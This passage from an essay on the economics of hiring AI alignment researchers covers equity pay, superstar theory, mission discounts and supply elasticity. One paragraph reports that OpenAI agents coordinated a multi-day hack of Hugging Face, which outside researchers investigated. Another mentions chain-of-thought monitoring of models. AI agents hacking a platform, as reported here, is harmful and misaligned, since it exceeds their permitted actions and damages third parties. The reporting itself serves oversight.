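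For a researcher with salary *s*, yearly pay at today's share price is

*s* + *g* × (*V*₁ / *V*₀) × *k*,

where *g* is the yearly value of the shares at the price when the company granted them, *V*₀ is the value of the whole company then, and *V*₁ is its value now. The last term, *k*, is the fraction of the company that the old shares still represent. It is below 1 because companies issue new shares to raise money. Anthropic, for instance, raised $30 billion in February 2026 and another $65 billion in May, according to the job site Welcome to the Jungle.

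Suppose Lena joined a company like Anthropic in January 2025, when investors valued it at $100 billion. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Her salary was $400,000, and she got $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, or $500,000 a year. By the end of 2026 the company is worth $600 billion, but the shares that existed when she joined make up 80% of it. Each of her shares is then worth 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 times its original price, so the shares that vest each year are worth $2.4 million.

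| | Salary | Shares per year | Total per year | Compared with METR's top salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena, at the 2025 price | $0.4M | $0.5M | $0.9M | 1.8 times |
| Lena, at the 2026 price | $0.4M | $2.4M | $2.8M | 5.6 times |
| Lena, if the 2026 price then halves | $0.4M | $1.2M | $1.6M | 3.2 times |
| METR, top of the range | $0.5M | – | $0.5M | 1 |

METR could offer Lena a salary about a quarter higher than her current one, but her total pay would fall by more than 80% once the shares are included.

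Half of Lena's shares have vested by the end of 2026. She keeps those, worth $4.8 million before tax, wherever she works next, and would lose only the other half by leaving. The vested shares may even make her easier to hire, since someone with several million dollars can afford to take a lower salary. A funder might therefore do better to wait until 2029, when the whole grant has vested, although the company will probably have given her new shares by then to keep her.

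If the same company offers a newcomer $500,000 a year in shares at the end of 2026, the newcomer gets fewer shares than Lena did because the price has risen. The newcomer's package is worth $900,000 a year on paper, and it becomes worth more only if the price keeps rising. A nonprofit therefore competes with a much smaller package if it recruits someone before they join a company than if it tries to hire them two years later.

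Shares can also give people who care little about being rich a reason to stay. Through its optional equity donation matching, Anthropic adds to what employees give to charity from their shares. If it matched gifts one for one, an employee who gave away $500,000 in shares could provide a nonprofit with $1 million, enough to pay two researchers about METR's top salary. Such an employee may reasonably think that staying does more for alignment than leaving would. Leaving would reduce what they could donate to the mission, so they have less reason to accept lower pay elsewhere.

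### The bid a nonprofit usually faces

For most alignment hires, the competing offer is a salary of a few hundred thousand dollars plus shares, like the newcomer's. The nine-figure offers went to a few dozen people at most, while Anthropic and OpenAI advertise alignment jobs to anyone qualified. The gap between METR's top salary and the newcomer's package is about $400,000 a year. Matt Deitke's package at Meta averaged about $62 million a year, more than 150 times that gap.

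People in Lena's position are harder to hire, and a company whose value has risen very fast may have hundreds of them. To make up her whole loss, a nonprofit would have to pay her over $2 million a year more than METR's top salary. That is out of proportion to everything else a small nonprofit pays, but far below Meta's top offers. The vesting schedule also limits how much people lose by leaving, because the very first employees, whose shares may have risen a hundredfold, have usually owned most of those shares for years.

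The adverts are less informative about pay at the very top. Companies don't advertise the job of leading an alignment team of a hundred, and METR's willingness to go "much higher" than its published range suggests that the range doesn't cover everyone it would like to hire. If alignment depends on a few such people, as step 2 of the argument claims, typical offers are the wrong ones to look at.

### What a funder gains by hiring outside the companies

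Companies already pay for a lot of alignment research. Anthropic's alignment team works on subjects including supervising models that are more capable than people, keeping models safe even if they try to cause harm, and automating alignment research. The team described in OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* studies how to train models to follow users' intent and report their limitations honestly. It publishes its results and builds them into the models OpenAI releases.

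A funder who hires Lena pays for all of her work but adds only the difference between what she does at the nonprofit and what she would have done at the company. If the company replaces her with someone who would not otherwise have worked on alignment, the field also gains a researcher. If the company doesn't fill her old post, the funder may have paid a great deal just to move her from one employer to another.

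The difference is largest for work that a company's own employees can't credibly do, however skilled they are. In August 2026, two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist investigated how OpenAI agents had coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* lists this investigation among the organisation's most important work. OpenAI's own researchers surely knew the systems better, but the public had less reason to believe a company's account of its own failure. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* describes similar work, including reviews of companies' risk analyses, and says that METR would be the obvious candidate to verify an agreement between companies to pause.

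Researchers outside companies can also pursue questions that companies neglect. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* involves projects of three to six months that aim to improve future models directly. That suits someone who likes quick experiments, but it is a poor fit for the more mathematical and philosophical parts of alignment, where useful results could take years. FAR.AI's *Research Lead* (2026) offers a research agenda of one's own and the chance to direct millions of dollars in grants to outside researchers who extend it. Some people may value this more than shares.

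Working for an AI company also limits a researcher's freedom to publish and criticise. OpenAI wants its oversight researchers to publish results that advance the science of alignment, but employees need their employer's agreement to release embarrassing findings. FAR.AI reports that it found major issues with an Anthropic model on the day of the model's release. Anthropic's staff may well have found the same issues earlier, but they could not have announced them on their own.

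This independence has limits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, backs the AI Safety Fund, which supports FAR.AI. METR has used companies' internal information about training in its evaluations, and a company that disliked the results could stop sharing it. A funder can reduce a nonprofit's reliance on industry-backed money by funding it directly, but even unlimited funding would not prevent companies from withholding information.

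### Access to models and computing power

The best reason to leave alignment researchers at AI companies is that the companies have the models. OpenAI's job listing *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* is for a team that studies whether people can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI uses the team's monitoring on its largest training runs. Outsiders can study the same question on smaller models, but they can't watch a frontier model as it learns or change its training when something looks wrong. OpenAI's oversight researchers also see how models behave with real users, and they can use records of human interventions to train the next model.

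Evaluating a frontier model also takes a lot of computing power, and Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the EU's AI Office would get enough. Britain's AI Security Institute has priority access to national supercomputers, which may partly make up for its salaries. A nonprofit with enough money can buy computing power too, but not access to the internals of someone else's model. Companies have a legitimate reason to be careful about granting that access, because each outsider who has it gives attackers another way in.

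How much access a researcher needs depends on the work. Someone who checks companies' safety claims needs some, but would lose most of their value by joining one of those companies. A theorist may need hardly any. But a researcher whose best ideas involve changing how frontier models learn is probably more useful at OpenAI or Anthropic than at METR, even if METR could match the pay.

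## What economic theory says a nine-figure price measures

Matt Deitke's yearly pay at Meta was roughly 120 times METR's top advertised salary. The superstar effect can turn a small gap in ability into a very large gap in pay, and some of what drove up prices in 2025 had little to do with ability. The ratio therefore doesn't show that Meta thought Deitke could do the work of 120 METR researchers.

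### How small differences become large ones

The economist Sherwin Rosen's 1981 paper *The Economics of Superstars* offers the standard explanation of why a few performers and authors earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. Rosen argues that one person's work, such as a recording, can reach a large market at little extra cost. He adds that quantity can't easily replace quality, since someone who wants to hear a great singer won't be satisfied with three mediocre ones.

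A simplified version of Rosen's model shows how this works. A concert of quality *z* is worth *v* × *z* to a listener, but it also takes up an evening, which is worth *s*. The most the listener will pay is then

*p* = *v* × *z* − *s*.

Suppose *v* is $1, an evening is worth $50, and two singers have qualities of 100 and 110. The first can charge $50 and the second $60, so a 10% advantage in quality becomes a 20% advantage in price. Because the better singer earns more per seat, larger halls are more worth renting for her. If her audience is also 20% larger, she takes in 44% more than her rival. If recordings let her sell to three times as many people as her rival does, she takes in 3.6 times as much, mostly because of her larger audience.

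Economists disagree about what the effect requires. Perri (2014) argues in *Substitution and Superstars* that Rosen's model doesn't need the condition about quantity and quality, because total earnings rise faster than talent when talented people produce more. In *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, Perri (2012) also argues that superstar pay can appear in markets without Rosen's conditions, and that small differences in quality may then not produce large differences in earnings. So a large pay gap is compatible with a small gap in ability but isn't evidence of one, and the best AI researchers might be far better than the rest.

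For chief executives there is at least a numerical estimate. Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, assume that a better executive raises the value of any firm by the same percentage, so the largest firms gain most and hire the best people. In their basic model, the extra pay for a slightly better executive is

extra pay = *C* × *S* × extra talent,

where *S* is the size of the firm and *C* measures how much talent affects its earnings. When they fitted the model to American data, they found that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a firm's value by only 0.016%. Yet the best one earns over 500% more. At a company worth $1 trillion, 0.016% is $160 million.

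Gabaix and Landier got the 0.016% by fitting their model to observed pay and company sizes, not by measuring anyone's talent directly. The figure doesn't transfer directly to AI, because companies have many researchers and only one chief executive. But researchers' pay probably depends on *S* too. Gabaix and Landier can attribute the whole sixfold rise in American chief executives' pay between 1980 and 2003 to a sixfold rise in the market value of large companies. If AI companies become six times as valuable, their best researchers could likewise become far more expensive without getting any better.

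### A laboratory with ten experiments

Epoch AI applied Rosen's idea to AI researchers in May 2026. The market is large, since ChatGPT has almost a billion users. They all rely on the same handful of models, so one researcher's improvement can reach all of them at once.

Epoch argues that quantity doesn't replace quality because computing power is scarce. If a frontier company can run only ten large experiments at a time, a superstar might get insights from three of them and a "merely very good" researcher from two. Hiring more of the very good researchers doesn't help much, because they end up with the same two insights.

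The example depends on the very good researchers having the same insights. Suppose instead that each has an independent 20% chance of learning something from each experiment. Two would find 3.6 insights on average, more than the superstar's three. A company should therefore pay a large premium for a superstar if its other researchers all miss the same things, and a smaller one if they miss different things. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth at a frontier company. Epoch says it doesn't know of a good way to quantify researcher quality, because existing tests use small, isolated tasks.

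Epoch also mentions a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which each additional researcher of the same quality adds much less than the one before, because they all search the same pool of ideas and the easy ones run out. In that model, another superstar adds little to a company that already has many. This may be part of why Meta, which was rebuilding its AI team, would pay more for some OpenAI researchers than OpenAI would pay to keep them.

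An alignment researcher's work can also reach a huge market. If a frontier company adopts a better way to train honest models, all its users benefit. But a nonprofit that develops the method earns nothing from those users, so the size of the market raises the researcher's value to the world without raising what the nonprofit can pay.

Whether several good alignment researchers can replace one exceptional one depends on the work. Having more people helps a lot when the task is to test many variants of a known method, because each person can try a different one. Choosing which of a few expensive experiments to run is closer to Epoch's example. If nobody below a certain level of ability can solve a problem, adding more people below that level doesn't help at all. Step 2 of the five-step argument, the claim that alignment needs people of the calibre that companies pay nine figures for, is most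 convincing if alignment is this last kind of problem. High pay at Meta can't show that it is, since Rosen's effect can produce pay this high even among people of nearly equal ability.

### The race, secrets and rivals

According to Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* (2025), leaders of AI companies keep raising their offers because they believe they are in a race to superintelligence whose winner will dominate the world. If winning is worth $1 trillion, a researcher who raises a company's chance of winning by 0.01 percentage points is worth $100 million to it. Epoch suggests that winning could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, in which case a far smaller increase in that chance would justify the same price.

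An ordinary business calculation can also justify a price like this. Meta made $62.4 billion in profit in 2024, so $100 million is 0.16% of one year's profit. Avi Goldfarb, who studies AI at the University of Toronto's business school, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley* that someone who raised Meta's numbers by 10% would be underpaid at $100 million. He also doubted that AI is a winner-take-all market, since in business "there can be lots of winners". If he is right, the race premium comes from a belief that may be false, but researchers will still receive it as long as the people running the companies hold that belief.

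Much of the value in a race is also private. When one company's chance of winning goes up by 0.01 percentage points, its rivals' combined chances go down by the same amount. Epoch compares this to high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade slightly faster with almost no benefit to society. An alignment researcher who lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points doesn't reduce anyone else's chance of surviving it. A funder could therefore reasonably value that researcher as highly as Meta values its top researchers, or more highly, but it has no expected winnings to pay them from.

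Another part of the price is for trade secrets, such as the results of experiments that would be very expensive for a rival to repeat. Most of these are little use to an alignment nonprofit, though it could learn something from a company's unpublished failures with safety training. Secrets also lose value as they leak or go out of date, so a funder willing to wait a year or two after someone leaves a company might pay less for them.

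People who have run teams also know which researchers are good. *Poaching, Raids, and Managerial Compensation* (Chen, Dal-Ri et al., 2025) models firms that poach managers partly for what they know about other workers, and that pay more for better information. Brazilian employment contract records fit the model's predictions. This knowledge could be worth as much to a safety funder as technical skill. If Yudkowsky is right that funders can't tell good alignment work from bad, they should pay well for someone who can judge it.

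Management ability is useful to both companies and nonprofits, but it is worth more where the budget is larger. A research manager who makes a company's $10 billion computing budget 1% more productive is worth $100 million. At a nonprofit with a $20 million budget, the same improvement is worth $200,000. The nonprofit's work may matter more per dollar, but it would have to matter 500 times as much for the manager to be worth the same in both jobs.

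A company may also hire someone to keep them away from a rival. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023) shows how this can happen even when the hire itself loses money. In an invented example along the lines of the paper's model, companies A and B each earn $100 million, and a start-up in an unrelated market earns $10 million. The start-up's staff wouldn't fit in well at A. If A buys the start-up, A's earnings rise to only $106 million, less than the $110 million the two earn separately. But there is a 50% chance that the staff would fit in very well at B. In that case, if A didn't buy the start-up, B would buy it and take business from A, whose earnings would fall to $85 million.

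If A buys now for $10 million, it ends up with $96 million. If it waits, it can expect $92.5 million, the average of $85 million and $100 million. So A buys, and the staff move to A, where they are less useful than before. A company that buys a patent for this reason can still license it to the rival, but it can't license its staff.

Benkert and colleagues find that this kind of hoarding is less common when companies bid at the same time, when the start-up can bargain hard, or when there are many competitors. The famous researchers of 2025 could bargain hard, and several companies knew who they were, so keeping them from rivals was probably a small part of their price. For alignment nonprofits, that part should be close to nothing, because METR loses very little when Redwood Research hires someone good. A funder who wants to slow AI down might value taking researchers away from the companies,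 but the companies could use their much larger budgets to make counteroffers or hire replacements.

### What a funder has to beat

When several employers bid for the same person, the winner pays roughly the most the runner-up was willing to pay, because the bidding stops once the runner-up drops out. In the earlier example, Dana was worth $100 million to her company over four years but received $52 million, perhaps because the next company would have gone no higher. If that company hadn't wanted her, her pay might have been closer to her reservation wage of $30 million, even though she would be just as good at her job.

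This helps explain why prices rose so suddenly in 2025. Meta started bidding for researchers whom only a few other companies had been seriously trying to hire, so prices jumped even though the researchers hadn't become several times more able between spring and summer.

The most the runner-up would pay is also only an estimate of what a researcher will contribute. When bidders' estimates differ, the winner tends to be one of the most optimistic, an effect economists call the winner's curse. Epoch concedes that companies may misjudge how much researcher quality matters, and Goldfarb said of the stars that "it's not obvious that they're being over- or underpaid".

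To hire Dana, a funder has to offer more than $42 million, which is her best rival offer minus her $10 million mission discount. But her company can make a counteroffer. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) model a labour market in which employers match outside offers and workers have their own preferences about moving. If Dana's company reacts like that, it can raise its offer up to the $100 million she is worth to it, and the funder then needs $90 million. For people their employers want to keep, current pay is therefore a minimum. In practice, companies don't counter every offer, because they don't want to encourage other employees to seek outside offers.

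Alignment may not be a separate, cheaper market, because the skills overlap with those used in capabilities research. Someone who can design training methods that make a model honest can often design ones that make it more capable. If so, alignment researchers get the same outside offers as other AI researchers, and a nonprofit has to compete with pay that partly reflects what the race and the secrets are worth to AI companies, even though it has no use for either.

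The objection is right about people who could do the same jobs. But companies paid nine-figure prices in large part for things that most alignment researchers don't have, such as recent experience leading a frontier company's largest training runs. Suppose Ines has just led such a run and could earn $20 million a year at a company. Tom comes from mathematics, could earn $600,000, and would be just as useful in a particular alignment job. A funder should hire Tom. More generally, it should look for people who are worth much more to alignment than to the companies. There will be few such people if alignment needs the qualities that make Ines expensive, but more if it needs theorists, auditors or good supervisors.

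### How much of new money goes into higher pay

The discussion so far has assumed a funder hiring one person. When funders together add a lot of money, they also raise the going rate, and part of what they spend goes to people who would have done the work anyway.

How large this part is depends on supply elasticity, *e*, the percentage rise in the number of researchers available when pay rises by 1%. If *e* stays constant, the number of researchers *L* depends on yearly pay *W* as

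*L* = *A* × *W*^*e*,

where *A* stands for everything else that affects supply, such as how many people have the training. Total payroll *P* is pay times the number of researchers:

*P* = *W* × *L* = *A* × *W*^(1+*e*).

Taking logarithms turns these products into sums. When ln *W* rises by some amount, ln *L* rises by *e* times that amount and ln *P* by 1 + *e* times. A share *e*/(1+*e*) of the increase in ln *P* therefore comes from employing more researchers, and the remaining 1/(1+*e*) comes from higher pay.

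With *e* at 0.25, the first share is a fifth, so doubling payroll multiplies the number of researchers by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and their pay by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. In a hypothetical field of 500 researchers who earn $400,000 each, funders who doubled the payroll from $200 million to $400 million would get about 574 researchers earning about $696,000 each.

| Supply elasticity | Researchers | Pay | New money per additional researcher |
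|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 574 (+15%) | $696,000 (+74%) | $2.7M |
| 1 | 707 (+41%) | $566,000 (+41%) | $970,000 |
| 4 | 871 (+74%) | $459,000 (+15%) | $540,000 |

At the lowest elasticity, each additional researcher costs almost seven times the original salary, because most of the new money goes to raises for the 500 existing researchers. A funder that divided its budget by the original salary would expect 500 new researchers but get 74. The raises aren't entirely wasted, since they may stop some people from leaving for a company.

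The same funder could face very different supply elasticities depending on how much time it has and where it recruits. Training a researcher takes years, so supply responds less to pay this year than over a decade. The number of people willing to work on alignment can respond strongly to pay even if the total number of AI researchers hardly changes, because people can switch from other AI work. The companies' payrolls are so much larger than those of safety nonprofits that the nonprofits could hire some of these people without noticeably raising pay across the industry.

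Gabaix and Landier show that if a small fraction of firms decide to pay more than the others, perhaps because they are poorly supervised, the pay of all chief executives can rise a lot, because other firms have to raise pay too or lose their people. If the same is true of AI researchers, Meta's offers made alignment researchers more expensive even at organizations where Meta never tried to hire. One generous safety funder could raise the other funders' costs in the same way, on a smaller scale.

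The formula also helps fill the gap between steps 4 and 5, where the argument needs a reason to expect that funders could afford newly created talent. More talent means a larger *A*. If the number of researchers available at any given pay rose by 15%, and payroll stayed at $200 million with *e* at 0.25, funders could employ about 12% more people at about 11% lower pay. Creating talent would thus lower researchers' pay, whereas bidding for existing researchers raises it. The effect is small unless there are many new researchers relative to everyone already in the market, including those the companies want.

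### Paying one person more than the rest

The same problem can arise inside a single organisation. A nonprofit with twenty researchers earning $250,000 each, a payroll of $5 million, might want to hire someone who will only come for $1 million. If the others accept the difference, the hire costs $1 million a year. If they all insist on the same pay, the payroll for 21 researchers rises to $21 million, so the hire costs $16 million a year, enough to hire 64 people at $250,000 each instead.

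Full matching is an extreme case. If the nonprofit closes a fraction *f* of the gap for everyone, the yearly cost in millions of dollars is

1 + 20 × *f* × 0.75,

which comes to $8.5 million when it closes half the gap. Even 10% makes the hire cost $2.5 million, two and a half times the salary in the contract.

Meta doesn't match everyone's pay to its best offers, and couldn't afford to, but its employees notice the gap. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Amy Anton, who recruits AI talent for the investment firm Lightspeed Venture Partners, said that public contests for expensive recruits can leave existing staff feeling undervalued, and that Meta might have trouble keeping people. A nonprofit probably faces a greater risk of this, because its staff may have accepted lower pay in the belief that everyone there was making the same sacrifice, and a highly paid new hire would show them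 otherwise.

A funder can reduce the problem by keeping the money off the nonprofit's payroll. It could give the recruit a fellowship, pay for a separate organisation, or offer a prize for finished work, as Yudkowsky suggests. Wide salary ranges like Redwood's also help, because people who join know from the start that some colleagues may earn more than twice as much.

### Stars and teams

Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in the *Nature* article *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* that technology companies have fallen for the legend of the "10x engineer", someone with ten times the impact of a colleague, while the most important science comes from teams. They cite a large study of papers published between 1900 and 2011, in which larger collaborations had more impact even after accounting for self-citation. The teams that Nobel laureates publish with have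 also grown over time. Sanders and Schneier credit strong institutions for the detection of gravitational waves and for Google DeepMind's advances in predicting protein structures.

They propose instead raising the pay of graduate students and postdocs, limiting the pay of prominent professors, and attracting people by offering intellectual freedom and a public purpose. A safety nonprofit could follow much of this advice and would also avoid the $16 million problem.

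The evidence on team size doesn't show that team members are interchangeable, though. A project may need a thousand people and still fail without three of them. Pacheco-Torgal (2026) similarly argues in the blog post *Harvard Is Wrong* that individuals often start the advances that large teams complete. One of the post's arguments is that each Nobel Prize goes to at most three people, but that limit is a rule of the prize and would apply even if every discovery took a thousand equal contributors. Pacheco-Torgal is more convincing in arguing that high pay can be rational if one breakthrough can redirect billions of dollars of investment.

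*Superstar Extinction*, by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, found that after a star scientist died, the publication rates of the scientist's collaborators, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% on average and did not recover. That loss is real and spread over many people, but it is far smaller than the 50% drop we would expect if stars doubled their collaborators' productivity.

In *How stars matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) studied 140 departments of evolutionary biology from 1980 to 2008. After a star arrived, a department's output per scientist rose by 46%. The scientists already there did not become more productive overall. Those working on related topics did, but those on unrelated topics became less productive, perhaps because the star's area took resources from theirs. Most of the improvement came from later recruits, whose average quality rose by more than 64%. Departments that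 were already improving may have found it easier to attract stars, so Agrawal and colleagues are cautious about calling the star the cause, although their further tests support that conclusion.

This is the best reply to Sanders and Schneier, because a star's help in building the team is a reason to pay for one even if everything they say about teams is right. Anton compared hiring a star to signing a quarterback whom other players want to join. The effect was strongest at departments outside the top ranks, which is encouraging for a little-known nonprofit. But one department's better recruits were probably another's loss, and Agrawal and colleagues think this zero-sum interpretation fits their results better. A safety funder would gain little if its star attracted people from METR or Redwood, and much more if they came from physics or from work on making AI more capable.

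Stars can also hold a field back. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that after eminent life scientists died early, their collaborators published less in the field but outsiders published markedly more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge living leaders of the field. Alignment is a small field, and nobody yet knows which approach will work, so a funder who pays a great deal for one prominent researcher should worry about discouraging people who would have tried another approach.

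## Studies of how researchers respond to pay

How much alignment research a funder can buy depends largely on the mission discount (how much pay researchers will give up for work they believe in) and on supply elasticity (how strongly the number of researchers responds to pay). Economists have estimated both for biologists, physicists and inventors, but apparently not for alignment researchers. The people they studied were also choosing between jobs that differed much less in pay than jobs at METR and Meta do.

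### Several offers to the same biologist

If scientists value freedom, jobs that offer more of it should pay less. Comparing the salaries of different people can hide this, because the best scientists often get both more freedom and higher pay. Suppose a strong biologist could earn $100,000 at a company that bans publishing or $75,000 at one that allows it, while a weaker one could earn $60,000 or $45,000. If the strong biologist chooses the job that allows publishing and the weaker one chooses the job that bans it, a survey would show that jobs with publishing pay more ($75,000 against $60,000), even though each biologist was offered a quarter less for the job that allows it.

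Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by asking biologists, most of them postdocs looking for a permanent job, about all the offers they had received. The 66 people in the sample had 166 research offers, with an average salary of a little over $60,000. Among offers to the same person, those that allowed publishing paid about a quarter less. The discount remained when Stern accounted for bonuses, stock options and promotion prospects, but disappeared when he compared offers without regard to who had received them.

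The estimate of a quarter is uncertain because over 90% of the offers allowed publishing and only about a dozen didn't. When Stern left out university jobs, the discount shrank and was only marginally significant. But offers with strong incentives to publish also paid about 20% less, even outside universities, so some discount probably exists. The biologists may also value publishing more than the discount suggests, because companies that take part in open science may learn of discoveries earlier and become more productive, and they can pass some of that gain on as higher pay.

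Differences between people affected pay more than publishing did. A biologist at the 75th percentile of Stern's estimates could expect offers almost 40% above the median biologist's for the same kind of job. Even at a quarter less pay in a job that allowed publishing, that person would cost about 5% more than the median biologist in a job that didn't.

### Scientists who would give up publishing for nothing

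Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, challenged the idea that scientists in general accept less pay to publish. They asked more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering about hypothetical jobs. The median candidate wanted 18% more pay to give up publishing, and 24% put no value on publishing, according to Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015). Over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would have given it up for no extra pay.

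An 18% premium for a job that doesn't allow publishing is the same as a 15% discount for a job that does, so the median candidate would accept a bit more than half the discount Stern estimated. Stern used real offers but very few of them, while Sauermann and Roach had many respondents, whose answers didn't affect their actual pay.

Researchers also choose employers according to what they value. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010), a survey of over 400 PhD students, found that those who preferred industry cared less about independence and publishing and more about salary and access to resources. If AI researchers are similar, people with a small mission discount are overrepresented at frontier companies, and a funder who estimated the discount from METR's staff would underestimate the pay needed to hire from OpenAI. Alignment researchers may be an exception, since many want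 access to a company's models for mission-related reasons.

The results on ability matter most for a funder looking for exceptional people. In Sauermann and Roach's 2014 study, candidates who considered themselves very able, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more money than other candidates to give up publishing, and they also wanted higher pay when they could publish. Suppose an excellent scientist would accept $110,000 if allowed to publish and $140,000 if not, while an average one would accept $90,000 if allowed to publish and $100,000 if not. Allowing publication saves the employer $30,000 on the excellent scientist and $10,000 on the average one, but the excellent one still costs $20,000 more. The best alignment researchers could likewise give up the most pay for the mission and still be the most expensive to hire.

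In *The Price of Silence*, based on a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, Sauermann and Roach point out that people who accept less pay in order to publish may be building a reputation that will earn them more later. Once they have that reputation, they may ask for a raise or leave. A young researcher who takes a low-paid job at a safety nonprofit because it leads to a job at Anthropic is making a similar investment, and the funder should expect to replace them.

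### From a quarter to 99%

METR's top advertised salary is about $500,000. Someone who could get $900,000 a year in salary and shares from a company would have to accept 44% less to work at METR, and someone with Matt Deitke's $62 million a year would have to accept 99% less. The biologists in Stern's study gave up about a quarter of a $60,000 salary.

We can't tell from these studies how the discount changes as the outside offer grows, because that depends on how much people value additional money once they have a lot. If a biologist would accept $45,000 instead of $60,000 for the sake of the work, at least three assumptions fit her choice. The work could be worth a fixed $15,000 to her, or a quarter of whatever she could earn elsewhere. Or extra money could lose its value quickly, so that each doubling of her pay adds half as much to her satisfaction as the one before.

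The third assumption holds if her satisfaction from yearly pay *W* is −1/*W*. If the work adds a constant amount *M*, her reservation wage *r* when her outside offer is *w* solves

−1/*r* + *M* = −1/*w*.

Her choice between $45,000 and $60,000 gives *M* = 1/45,000 − 1/60,000 = 1/180,000, and therefore

*r* = 1 / (1/*w* + 1/180,000).

However large *w* becomes, *r* never reaches $180,000.

| Outside offer per year | Lowest acceptable pay if the work is worth a fixed $15,000 | If it is worth a quarter of the offer | If extra money quickly loses value |
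|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| $900,000 | $885,000 | $675,000 | $150,000 |
| $5 million | $4.99 million | $3.75 million | $174,000 |
| $62 million | Just under $62 million | $46.5 million | $179,000 |

All three assumptions fit the biologist perfectly. Under the last one, METR could hire her away from any offer, but under the other two it couldn't beat even the $900,000 offer.

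For someone who spends the money on themselves, the fixed sum is the least plausible assumption, because a second fortune improves a life much less than the first. The fixed sum fits better for someone who plans to give nearly all of the money away, because a charity can often do about as much good with the tenth million as with the first. A quarter of the candidates in Sauermann and Roach's survey put no value on publishing, so for them there was no discount to extrapolate.

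Stern's result is therefore a reasonable guide when two employers' offers differ by 20% or 30%, but a weak one for comparing METR's salary with a company's salary plus shares. For offers as large as Deitke's, it supports almost no conclusion except that some people will accept less money to do the work they want and others won't.

### What refusals of Meta's offers reveal

Stern knew the terms of each job offer a biologist was comparing. The researchers who turned Meta down in 2025 chose between very large sums, but outsiders rarely know the terms of even one of an AI researcher's options.

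A hypothetical researcher, Mei, has $30 million in unvested OpenAI shares and refuses $100 million from Meta over the same period. If she expects OpenAI's share price to stay where it is, she gives up $70 million by staying. If she expects it to triple, she gives up only $10 million, and if she expects it to quadruple, she gains $20 million. Outsiders who see her refuse can't tell which she expects. Even giving up $70 million would show only that she prefers OpenAI to Meta, and she might still refuse to work at a nonprofit for $500,000.

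We can learn a little more from acceptances. Someone who left OpenAI for Meta wasn't willing to give up the difference in pay, whatever it was, to stay. But the people who left may never have cared much about OpenAI's mission, so we can't infer much from them about those who stayed.

The retention data have a similar problem. By SignalFire's count, Anthropic was already keeping a larger share of its staff than Meta before Meta made its offers. That could be because people at Anthropic value the mission, but it could equally be because they were waiting for their shares to vest.

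A better test would follow employees whose shares have fully vested and who haven't received large new grants. They can leave without losing much, so if many of them moved to nonprofits, their mission discount would have to be large. A survey like Stern's would be better still, and fairly cheap. It would ask everyone who had offers from both a company and a safety nonprofit what each offer included and what they thought the shares would be worth.

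### More research or higher salaries

*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) uses US government spending on research and development to study the supply elasticity of scientists. Most of that spending goes to pay, and the number of scientists changes slowly. Using national survey data on wages, Goolsbee found that the spending raised scientists' pay significantly, so estimates of how much research it buys may be 30 to 50% too high.

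The raises were largest in fields related to defence. During the military build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy. Goolsbee estimates that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article on the writer Virginia Postrel's website, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, got no such raises. This makes it less likely that pay in defence fields rose only because engineers in all fields were earning more.

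As a rough illustration, if the total payroll for physicists had also grown by 11%, raises would account for a little over half of the growth. Federal money paid for only some physicists, so the total may have grown by less, in which case raises would account for a larger share. Employers without government money had to pay the higher wages too, which is why Goolsbee concludes that public spending crowds out private research.

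In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, Romer (2001) used this result to argue for paying to train scientists instead of paying companies to hire them. If the number of researchers is fixed, any increase in spending goes entirely to their pay. A subsidized company may hire more people, but only by taking them from other companies.

Romer thought that American universities kept the number of scientists from growing. Students had little idea what scientists earned. When his research assistant asked 60 leading science and engineering departments for information, none sent the distribution of their graduates' salaries, while seven of ten business schools included salary information in their application packets. Universities also seemed to push students out of science. Among white students, 21% first intended to take a degree in natural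 science or engineering, but only 13% of graduates had one. At selective universities, 54% of students in second-level maths courses got an A or a B, compared with 85% in English.

Foreign students responded much more. Between 1986 and 1995, as American universities expanded their PhD programmes in science and engineering, the number of these PhDs awarded each year rose from 8,000 to 10,000 for US citizens and from 4,500 to 9,000 for noncitizens. A funder can therefore choose to look for researchers among foreign students, whose numbers grew faster.

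To increase supply, Romer proposed paying universities about $1 billion a year for additional science graduates, or roughly $10,000 each, and funding fellowships of $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study. This is the closest that established economics comes to the last step of the five-step argument, that when people are scarce, creating more of them can be better than bidding for those who already exist. But Romer wanted to do this through ordinary teaching, at a tiny fraction of the price of recruiting Deitke. His argument supports training programmes for alignment researchers at least as much as human intelligence enhancement.

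He also suggested that training might create the taste for science that Stern had measured, or that PhD programmes might attract people who already had it. Stern's data don't show which explanation is right. If training does create it, a good alignment programme could increase its graduates' mission discount as well as their skill, making them cheaper to hire for years afterwards.

### Changing employers and changing fields

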